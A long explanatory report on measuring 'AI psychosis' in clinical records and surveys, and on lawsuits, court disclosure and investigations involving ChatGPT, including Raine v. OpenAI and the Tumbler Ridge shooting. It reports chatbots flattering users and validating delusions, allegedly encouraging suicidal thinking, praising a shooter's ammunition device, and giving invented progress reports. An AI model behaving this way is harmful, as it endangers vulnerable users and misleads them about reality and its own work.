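How patients entered the groups could also explain part of the difference. A patient who attends a clinic every month for the whole study period has about 40 notes that might mention getting a recipe from ChatGPT, while one who arrived last week has only a few. The neutral group therefore probably contains too many long-term patients, which would make first episodes look unusually common among the AI psychosis cases. Doctors may also look harder for a trigger when someone becomes psychotic for the first time than when a patient with long-standing schizophrenia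 gets worse.

People having a first psychotic episode may have had earlier psychiatric problems. In the AI psychosis group, 25 of the 28 patients had a history of taking psychiatric medication, including at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode. All 73 patients in the study had a psychotic disorder, so it has no comparison with chatbot users who stayed well and can't show whether using a chatbot makes a first episode more likely.

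### Catalyst, amplifier, coauthor and object

The Vanderbilt team also sorted the 28 cases by the role the chatbot seemed to play, using four types proposed by Flathers, Roux and Torous.

| Type | Part played by the chatbot | Vanderbilt patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
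| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| None of the four | | 1 |

The types overlap, and a rater could defend assigning Pierre's patient to any of the four. She had never been psychotic before, which suggests that ChatGPT was a catalyst, but she described a long-standing tendency to "magical thinking", which suggests it was an amplifier. ChatGPT also helped her develop the story of her brother's digital remains, and it became part of her delusions when she thought it was testing her. At Vanderbilt, the raters agreed on 83% of cases, and a third person settled the rest.

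Whether a chatbot counts as a catalyst or an amplifier depends on whether symptoms began before the patient used it, and the notes often rely on the patient's memory for the timing. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes amplifiers more narrowly than Vanderbilt does, as reinforcing the early symptoms that can precede a full psychotic illness. A chatbot that worsened the delusions of someone who had had schizophrenia for twenty years would be an amplifier under Vanderbilt's definition but not under this one.

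The absence of coauthors probably reflects the limits of medical notes more than the behaviour of chatbots. A psychiatrist might write that ChatGPT "confirmed" a patient's beliefs, which fits the amplifier type. Recognising a coauthor usually requires reading the conversation to see how the user and the chatbot built the story together. In the interviews by Yang and colleagues, users often described developing complex theories jointly with a chatbot, and the Stanford transcripts contain many examples. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that include chat logs.

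### Where cases drop out

A case has to pass several steps before a keyword search can find it. Suppose chatbots worsen psychosis in 1,000 people in a region, and that the following invented shares get through each step:

| Step | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The person reaches a service whose records the researchers search | 50% | 500 |
| The chatbot comes up in an appointment | 20% | 100 |
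| The clinician writes it down | 70% | 70 |
| The note contains one of the search terms | 80% | 56 |

People who become ill may not appear in the records of the hospital being studied because they recover without care, die before anyone treats them, or go to a private therapist or another hospital. Treatment also often starts late, so someone who became ill in the last months of a study may reach a hospital only after the study ends.

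The second step probably loses the most people. According to Petrova, clinicians in the Danish service don't routinely ask patients about technology use, so the patient or a relative has to bring it up. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist who has treated several people with psychosis linked to chatbots, told the Star Tribune that most of these patients had shown him transcripts (*What is 'AI psychosis' and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?*). In the other cases, relatives mentioned the chatbot.

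Many patients don't mention their chatbot use. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 19% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of those, 63% had told nobody they had done so, and only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Most of these young people did not have psychosis. People with psychosis might be more secretive, or they might be eager to tell everyone if they believed they had made a great discovery.

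A patient may also mention the chatbot but not what they discussed with it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, notes that this has happened in some reported cases. A psychiatrist who hears only that a patient "uses ChatGPT a lot" can't tell whether the chatbot has been helping him with job applications or reinforcing his belief that he is a prophet.

Even when the chatbot comes up, the clinician may not record it, or may record only that the patient spends his nights online. Researchers have to search free-text notes because AI psychosis has no diagnostic code, and it seems unlikely to get one soon. In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, which covers 97 responses from early 2026, most experts rejected a separate diagnosis.

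The choice of search terms matters because clinicians don't always name ChatGPT. At Vanderbilt, clinicians identified it as the product in 15 of the 28 AI psychosis cases. The Danish search would have found the other 13 only if their notes used the word "chatbot" or one of its misspellings. A note that a patient "talks to Replika every night" would not match. Broader terms such as "AI" find more cases but also more irrelevant notes that someone has to read.

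Vanderbilt's search also required a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, which would exclude a patient whose chatbot use contributed to an eating disorder or to self-harm without psychosis. In Denmark, 27 of the 38 cases mainly involved something other than delusions, so a similar restriction there would probably have removed most of them.

### Why mentions can rise without more harm

In the Danish records, notes describing potentially harmful chatbot use became more frequent over time. Østergaard, who led the study, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that part of the increase is probably due to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. In the invented example above, if the chatbot came up in 60% of appointments instead of 20%, the search would find 168 cases instead of 56, even though chatbots had harmed the same number of people.

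The notes on 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That period makes up about 57% of the study, so a steady rate would have put about 16 patients in it. GPT-4o's sycophancy could have contributed to the excess, but so could more people using chatbots and more doctors asking about them. Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish causation.

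Tracking harmless mentions alongside harmful ones would help a little. Suppose a hospital's notes mention chatbots for 20 patients one year, six of them harmed, and for 80 patients the next, 24 of them harmed. Both numbers have quadrupled, so a general increase in use or recording could explain the whole rise. If 60 of the 80 had been harmed instead, something else would have changed, but it could still be that staff had read about AI psychosis and started to record only the worrying cases.

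Asking every patient the same question every year would remove most of this uncertainty. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* proposes topics for such questions: what AI the patient uses and why, how attached they are to it, whether it affects their sense of reality or creates risks, and how it affects their daily life. Even then, patients might become more willing to answer honestly as chatbots became a more ordinary topic.

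### What clinicians report in surveys

Surveys can find cases that clinicians remember but never recorded in searchable form. The largest collection of accounts comes from The New York Times, whose reporters Jennifer Valentino-DeVries and Kashmir Hill heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. According to *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*, which summarises their January 2026 article, more than 30 described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts. Many also mentioned benefits, such as chatbots helping patients understand a diagnosis. The newspaper had separately documented more than 50 psychological crises linked to chatbots since the previous year.

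These numbers don't yield a rate, because clinicians who had seen a dramatic case had more reason to talk to a reporter. One account, in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026), does include a denominator. A forensic psychiatrist in California says that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she evaluated in a year for violent felony charges. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from about 1% to 22%, and the estimate applies only to defendants referred for psychiatric evaluation.

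Some patients appear in more than one kind of evidence. The Becker's article mentions a health professional on ADHD medication who decided, after two nights with a chatbot, that her dead brother was communicating with her. She is almost certainly Pierre's patient. A Vanderbilt psychologist told the newspaper about seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI, and some of them are probably among the 28 in the hospital's study. Adding up case reports, record searches and surveys would count these people two or three times.

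The American Psychological Association used a random sample for its April 2026 survey, which avoids the problem of recruiting through a newspaper, but only 1,242 of the more than 22,000 psychologists it invited took part. The association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that, among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. In the same group, 36% reported some dependency, and 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy ways of coping.

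The 15% is a share of psychologists, not of patients. Suppose 100 psychologists each see 50 patients, and 15 of them have one patient whose delusions a chatbot made worse. Then 15% of psychologists have seen the problem, but it affects 15 of 5,000 patients, or 0.3%. The figure can also hide additional cases, because a psychologist with ten such patients counts only once.

Differences in wording and recruitment can greatly change survey results. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 77% of psychologists in the APA survey had patients who were using AI. In the Society of Digital Psychiatry's survey, a third of mental health professionals had encountered patients using AI for mental health purposes, which is a narrower category.

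Surveys also mix what clinicians have seen with what they expect. In the APA survey, 97% of psychologists said that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, a far larger share than had noticed delusions in their own patients. *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, which analyses comments from 354 clinicians in 25 countries, also reports concern about suicidality, psychosis and dependency. Such comments help researchers decide what to look for, but they don't show how many patients are affected.

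### How much the records miss

Østergaard describes the Danish cases as "the tip of the iceberg". The best support for this is *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a survey of all new patients at a psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany, from October 2025 to March 2026. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Another 236 skipped the question, but a model based on their age, sex and diagnoses predicted a similar share among them.

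Chatbots came up in the Danish notes of only 126 of nearly 54,000 patients (0.23%), counting use for any purpose. The Danish and Essen groups differ in many ways. The Danish search started before ChatGPT existed and covered inpatients, outpatients and emergency patients. The Essen patients were all psychotherapy outpatients, and they answered later, when chatbots were more popular. But the gap is so large that these differences are unlikely to explain all of it. Even if only 3% of the Danish patients had ever used a chatbot, chatbots would have come up in the notes of fewer than one user in ten.

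That is strong evidence that the notes miss most chatbot use, but weaker evidence that they miss most serious harm. A psychiatrist has little reason to record that a patient asked ChatGPT about anxiety, but much more reason to record that the patient refused medication on its advice. People with severe psychosis are also more likely to be hospitalized than people whose worries a chatbot has made slightly worse. The cases missing from the notes may therefore be mostly milder ones.

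The notes can also overstate harm. Østergaard's team counted cases of possible harm, and a clinician who has read about AI psychosis may put too much blame on a chatbot for an illness that was already developing. At Vanderbilt, the raters agreed on how to classify 86% of patients, so about one in seven needed a third opinion. Reclassifying a few of these patients would noticeably change a total of 28.

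Nobody can calculate the true number of cases from the recorded number without knowing what share of cases the notes capture. If Vanderbilt's notes captured half of the patients whose psychosis had been worsened by chatbots, the true number would be 56, but if they captured one in twenty, it would be 560.

A hospital could estimate the share of chatbot-related cases that its notes capture by interviewing every new patient with psychosis about chatbot use and comparing the answers with the notes written before the interview. Suppose interviews with 100 patients identify 12 whose symptoms a chatbot seems to have worsened, and the earlier notes mention the chatbot for three of them. The notes would have captured 25% of the cases, so the hospital would multiply its recorded count by about four. But with only 12 cases, the right multiplier could be anywhere from about 2 to 18, so several hospitals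 would have to pool their results.

The Essen study shows that a busy clinic can ask hundreds of patients such questions within six months. It doesn't provide the missing share, because the clinic focuses on conditions such as depression, anxiety and eating disorders, and the questionnaire had no questions about delusions. Among the chatbot users who answered a question about crises, about 61% had turned to a chatbot during a crisis. Two thirds of those had found it unhelpful, but that doesn't mean it harmed them.

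Interviews alone would also not show whether heavy chatbot use was a symptom of the illness or one of its causes. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist and one of Pierre's co-authors, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. He and his colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, are working with Stanford to study patients' chat logs, which could show whether the first signs of illness came before or after the long conversations.

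## Lawsuits, court disclosure and official investigations

Patients and relatives can show a doctor what a chatbot wrote, but they rarely know what the company knew about it. A court can order the company to hand over the conversations and its internal records, such as automatic flags, reviewers' notes and managers' emails.

### From a complaint to the public record

A US lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out what the plaintiffs accuse the company of doing. Anyone can usually read it from the day of filing. Complaints about chatbots often quote real messages, because the family already has the chat history. The plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote. The company replies with an answer, which contains its denials and its own choice of messages. Everything in the two documents is an allegation until someone proves it.

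The company can also ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether the law would give them a remedy, so a refusal to dismiss does not show that the claims are true. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports one such refusal, in a suit over two deaths. The federal judge let the suit continue because parallel cases in state court would not resolve all of its claims, a reason unrelated to whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

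Both sides must preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit. Outsiders see how they do this only if the sides argue about it in court, as they did when The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The newspapers complained in January 2025 that OpenAI was deleting records of ChatGPT's output. In May, Magistrate Judge Wang scheduled a conference on the deletions (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*) and ordered OpenAI to keep these records from then on. OpenAI objected that the order violated users' privacy on an unprecedented scale (Law360, *OpenAI*), but Wang declined to change it.

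OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within about 30 days. If the family of someone who was harmed first speaks to a lawyer six months after a chat was deleted, there may be no copy left for a court to order OpenAI to preserve or disclose.

In discovery, each side can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from the other. The public mostly sees the disputes over these demands. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI litigation, reports that in March Wang ruled in the copyright case that OpenAI had not properly prepared an employee to testify on its behalf. She also ordered the company to hand over the journal of its president, Greg Brockman. A journal may record managers' reasons for a decision, which chat logs cannot show.

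Judges usually issue a protective order before the parties exchange sensitive documents. The order limits who may read them and typically allows their use only in that lawsuit. A plaintiff's expert could therefore find clear evidence of a dangerous fault but not be allowed to tell other researchers.

A document can become public when one side files it with the court to support an argument. The public has a general right to see court records, so a party that wants a document sealed has to justify this to the judge. Evidence presented at trial usually becomes public too. The jury's verdict is a finding, which in a civil case means the jury thought the claim more likely true than not. If the parties settle, outsiders may learn only that the case has ended.

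| Stage | What outsiders can usually see | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint and answer | Both documents | Allegations |
| Preservation | Any dispute about deleted evidence | Allegations and court orders |
| Discovery | Disputes about what each side must hand over | Produced documents, mostly confidential |
| Evidence filed with the court | Whatever the judge does not seal | Produced documents |
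| Trial | Exhibits, testimony and verdict | Findings |
| Settlement | Often only that the case has ended | No finding |

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT and sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thinking and that OpenAI's software had repeatedly detected the danger.

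According to the complaint, the software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. If these figures are right, even a company that acted only on scores above 90% had 23 opportunities to respond. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a statement by the family's law firm, Edelson, says that "no meaningful intervention followed".

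The Raines filed their lawsuit before discovery, so OpenAI's records are needed to confirm which flags existed at the time, what the software did with them and whether a person saw any. Steven Adler had the same problem with Allan Brooks's transcripts, which couldn't show what happened inside the company while Brooks was still chatting. A court can order OpenAI to produce those records and require employees to explain them under oath.

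OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also accused the family's lawyers of quoting his messages without context. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so the public has two summaries of the conversations, one from each side.

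The summaries could both be true, since a chatbot could recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous replies. A full transcript would show how often each happened and in what order. The hardest question in the case is whether Adam would have lived if the replies had been better, and to answer it a jury would also need evidence about his life outside the chat.

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the case with Brooks's suit and others in a petition to coordinate them before one judge. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge granted the petition in January, partly so that the cases could share discovery, although one plaintiffs' lawyer objected. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), the judge stayed the cases until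 the courts assigned a trial judge.

By July a judge was planning the next steps, and lawyers expected the roughly two dozen suits to double in number. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) says the litigation could last for years. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* said the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The claim that ChatGPT caused Adam's death remains an allegation.

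### The later suits by families

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Discovery could test this claim well, because there are usually written records of such warnings.

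Many of the coordinated cases are about delusions as well as suicide. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists the reinforcement of delusional beliefs among the harms the plaintiffs allege. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arise from GPT-4o.

In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Police said her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. According to Fortune (2025), the suit alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Adams did not own the account, so her estate could not export the chat history as a surviving user could. When the person harmed is not the user, discovery may be the only way to obtain the conversations.

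Other families have sued since. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's suit over her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father told KQED that "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions. He believes these exchanges convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Software that looks for explicit talk of suicide could miss a conversation like that, and a relative might mistake it for schoolwork.

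Lawsuits overrepresent the gravest cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cites the motion for coordination, which describes eight cases, five of them over deaths. But the Human Line Project collected 185 accounts, in which relatives or friends reported four suicides. A lawsuit takes years, and lawyers have little reason to take on a case with modest losses or no surviving chat log, so people who lost a friendship or a few weeks' sleep are unlikely to sue.

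The number of suits is also a poor measure of the number of users involved. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) lists 33 coordinated cases at the start of December, most of them about different users. But in federal court, 37 suits concern one user's conversations, those of the 18-year-old who carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

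### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said that an automated system detected her account in June 2025. OpenAI sent the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

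Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it did not detect her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

The failure therefore came after the first detection. Software flagged the conversations and people read them, whereas none of Brooks's flags is known to have reached a human reviewer. But after the ban, her new account began with a clean record, so a system that relied on users' history would have lost what the company had learned about her.

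Hindsight makes OpenAI's decision not to call the police look easier than it was. Suppose a company bans 2,000 users a year for violent content and two of them later attack someone. If the company referred every banned user, the police would receive 1,000 names for each attacker. If it referred only users who had named a target, a weapon and a date, the police might receive 20 names, with neither attacker among them. Outsiders know about this account because of the shooting, and they can't tell whether OpenAI's threshold was unreasonable without knowing how many similar accounts it reviewed and what those users went on to do.

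O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot. She said OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria. She also said it had made some of the changes several months before the letter. If OpenAI had applied those changes to accounts it had already banned, it might have referred this account before February.

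### Who decided not to call the police

The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived the Tumbler Ridge shooting with severe injuries, sued OpenAI first in Canada. Patriquin (2026), in *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*, reported her claim in British Columbia's Supreme Court in March. In April, seven families sued in federal court in San Francisco. NPR reports that they accuse OpenAI of negligence for failing to report the user and of supplying a dangerously defective product.

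Students, teachers and a principal filed thirty more lawsuits on September 2. Bond (2026) describes their main new allegation in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations and policy team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane's part "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but cannot yet support it from direct knowledge.

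OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no part. O'Leary's letter, written months earlier, gives the company's conclusion but doesn't mention whether any reviewer disagreed with it.

| Statement | Who makes it | Standing in December 2026 |
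|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the account in June 2025, people reviewed it and OpenAI banned it | OpenAI | Admitted |
| Investigators recommended telling the police | Plaintiffs | Allegation |
| Public relations staff overruled them | Plaintiffs | Allegation, which OpenAI denies |
| OpenAI did not give sufficient reasons to seal the chats | The court | Ruling on access, not on blame |

The chat logs would show the material the reviewers had, so readers could judge how credible the threat looked. But the logs can't resolve the second or third statement, because only reviewers' notes, staff messages or testimony could show what the reviewers recommended and who made the decision.

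OpenAI has asked the court to send the cases to Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises the company's argument that much of the evidence about causation is in British Columbia, along with police officers, mental health providers and school officials whom a Californian court can't compel to testify. The plaintiffs have an interest in staying in California, where OpenAI's staff and records are. Still, those records could show what the company knew without showing what the school, the police or a doctor knew, or whether a call from OpenAI would have prevented the attack.

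The man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University allegedly consulted ChatGPT. In a suit over the shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to make when reviewers have read a user's conversations. If courts hold companies liable mainly for dangers they knew about, a company might be tempted to monitor conversations less closely. But doing so also carries a legal risk, because plaintiffs sue over inadequate testing and safeguards too.

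### The ruling on the chat logs

The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep Van Rootselaar's chats sealed on December 3, 2026. Corley found that OpenAI had not given the specific and compelling reasons needed to outweigh the history of public access to court records and the policies favouring disclosure. She called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the conversations.

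The magazine Mother Jones had published two articles about them that autumn, one of which quoted unnamed sources. It reported, for example, that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device that Van Rootselaar had made "super cute". The filed logs should show how typical such replies were, which is hard to judge from a leaked excerpt without seeing what came before and after it.

OpenAI made three arguments for secrecy:

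- It cited British Columbia's privacy law. Corley called this a "vague reference" and noted that nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more since the request. The provincial government, which is also suing OpenAI, opposed sealing.
- It pointed to the continuing police investigation into the shooting. The police had not asked the court to seal anything.
- It relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts when providers of electronic communications can disclose what their users write. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

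If the Act covers chatbots, companies in other cases could use it to resist many demands for conversations. But Corley decided only that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act does, and other judges don't have to follow her.

She allowed the narrow redactions the plaintiffs had requested for conversations with practical advice on explosives and other weapons. The parties have 14 days to discuss how to file those under seal. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, including its alleged replies to requests for violent sexual fantasies. Removing those replies would have hidden much of what the public needs to assess the chatbot's behaviour.

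The logs were not yet public on December 5, and Corley set their release for December 8. The ruling concerns the logs of Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people and is dead and can't object, so it gives little guidance on how a judge would treat the chats of a living user who had harmed nobody.

### State attorneys general and regulators

State governments are also suing, starting with Florida in June 2026. Florida's attorney general is separately conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the university shooting. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The complaints are therefore closer to one set of allegations than to the results of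 eight separate investigations.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples of unsafe behavior include encouraging delusions, failing to discourage suicide and giving dangerous medical advice. They also argue that the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion serve to build dependence on it, and that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

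In their wrongful death case, Adam Raine's parents have to connect ChatGPT's replies to his death. A state suing OpenAI for deception has to compare what the company told consumers with what was true, so it has reason to demand internal test results and counts of bad replies across all users. OpenAI's estimates of October 2025 did not include starting rates or the precision of its detectors. A state could seek both in discovery, although a protective order might then keep them from the public.

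Regulators can demand documents without suing. British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who is investigating matters related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, ordered OpenAI to produce certain documents. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court in October 2026 to review the demand. That autumn, OpenAI also cited British Columbia's privacy law in California as a reason to keep the chats secret, while contesting the demand from the office that enforces privacy law in the province. The two positions can be consistent, since a company may doubt a regulator's powers and still have duties to its users, but together they would have reduced what outsiders could read.

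In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies test and monitor for harm to children and teenagers and how they profit from engagement. The commission used its section 6(b) power, which lets it collect information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

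A Federal Trade Commission study under section 6(b) can put the same questions to several companies, which no family's lawsuit can do. If the companies count harms in comparable ways, their answers could show whether ChatGPT is in the news so often because of how many people use it or because of how it behaves. But these studies protect confidential business information and tend to be slow. The commission sent similar orders to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024, and chatbot companies can replace their models several times in a period that long.

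### Twenty million logs not chosen for harm

In the newspapers' copyright suit, by contrast, the newspapers needed ordinary conversations as well as incriminating ones, because they wanted to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million de-identified logs, then tried to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million.

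OpenAI objected that most of the conversations were irrelevant to the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes the company's argument that no court would make Google hand over "millions of irrelevant Gmail messages". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang was not persuaded and in December again found that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given the de-identification and the protective order. OpenAI (2025) noted in its objection that she had also ordered it to give the logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action.

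District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). OpenAI had relied on a case about secret and possibly illegal wiretaps, but National Law Review explains that Stein saw a much weaker privacy interest here, because users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations and nobody disputed that it held them legally. He also rejected the argument that Wang had to choose the least burdensome method, such as searching the logs for certain terms.

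According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the logs come from consumer accounts between December 2022 and November 2024. They exclude temporary chats, deleted chats and conversations on ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses. OpenAI removed personally identifiable information, though the firm says it is unclear how thoroughly. A strict confidentiality order covers the whole set.

A sample of this size would be valuable for studying rare harms. If 1 conversation in 10,000 contained delusion reinforcement, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 2,000 cases. If a perfect detector found them all, researchers could estimate the rate to within about 4%. With the imperfect detector from the earlier example, someone would have to read nearly 22,000 flagged private chats to find most of the cases.

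Safety researchers would need permission from OpenAI or the court to study the logs. The newspapers' lawyers and experts received them for the copyright dispute and are bound by the confidentiality order. The public right of access that helped to open the Tumbler Ridge chats applies to court records, which don't include the millions of conversations that were handed to the newspapers but never filed. Researchers would probably also need a new privacy review, because a search for mental health crises would pick out the conversations that users would least want strangers to read.

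The sample also has gaps that matter more for studying harm than for copyright. It ends in November 2024, about five months before the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and six before Brooks asked his question about pi. It excludes deleted chats, so conversations that people regretted and deleted are missing. If de-identification also removed the links between conversations from the same account, researchers could not follow a user from one conversation to the next.

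The newspapers may not have everything they are entitled to. In July 2026 they accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's output, and they asked the court to punish it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If the claim about the tools is true, OpenAI could have searched its logs more easily than it let the court believe, and families suing over a death would have reason to ask what else those tools can find.

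## Privacy limits, disclosure duties and access for outside researchers

The newspapers' lawyers received 20 million conversations, and nobody asked the people who wrote them. Anyone who searches private chats for rare harms also uses people's words for a purpose they didn't choose. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The harm is serious.
2. Nobody can find it without searching conversations.
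3. Finding it prevents injuries.
4. The benefit outweighs the intrusion.

Searching private conversations can mean that software counts poor replies and reports a total, that a reviewer reads one person's messages, or that a company calls the police. The arguments for searching don't support all three equally well.

### Seriousness and the alternatives

The deaths and hospital stays are serious, but people also discuss suicide in letters and on the phone, and hardly anyone wants the post office to open letters or the phone company to listen in. Unlike a phone company, a chatbot company has a product that writes half of the conversation, and it has a duty to check what that product does. OpenAI's model, for example, told Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. This duty justifies checking the chatbot's messages more than searching for users' secrets, although a reviewer often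 can't judge a chatbot's message without reading the user's message before it.

The second premise is true for counting cases and for finding the ones that nobody noticed, but false if it means that nobody would otherwise know about the problem. Researchers learned a great deal about delusion reinforcement from reports, donated transcripts and hospital records, but those sources miss people who tell nobody, and they can't show how many similar conversations ended harmlessly. Counting needs only a random sample. If a service handles a billion conversations a month and analysts sample a million, 99.9% of the conversations remain unexamined.

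### Whether looking helps

OpenAI's record gives reasons for doubt. Its tools could flag the messages Brooks received, but nobody is known to have acted on them. Its reviewers read Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations but didn't call the police. Sam Altman later said he was "deeply sorry" for that, DW reports. These failures came after detection, so they support responding better as much as searching less.

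Searching conversations helps most reliably when it leads a company to change its model. OpenAI searched for conversations in which users' moods worsened and found faults such as invented progress reports. Fixing those faults would protect every user without identifying anyone.

Searching conversations can also do damage if it makes people stop confiding. Most of the young Americans in the survey who had turned to a chatbot when distressed had told no one about it, and some may have chosen a chatbot because they expected privacy. Suppose 1,000 suicidal people a week confide in a chatbot, and its replies persuade a quarter of them to seek help. The company then announces that it may alert relatives, and 200 people stop confiding. Among the 800 who still confide, alerts bring help to 40 who would not otherwise have got it. But 50 of the 200 who stopped would have been persuaded by the chatbot's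 replies to seek help, and now are not. Ten more people a week go without help, while the company's figures show a 20% fall in talk of suicide.

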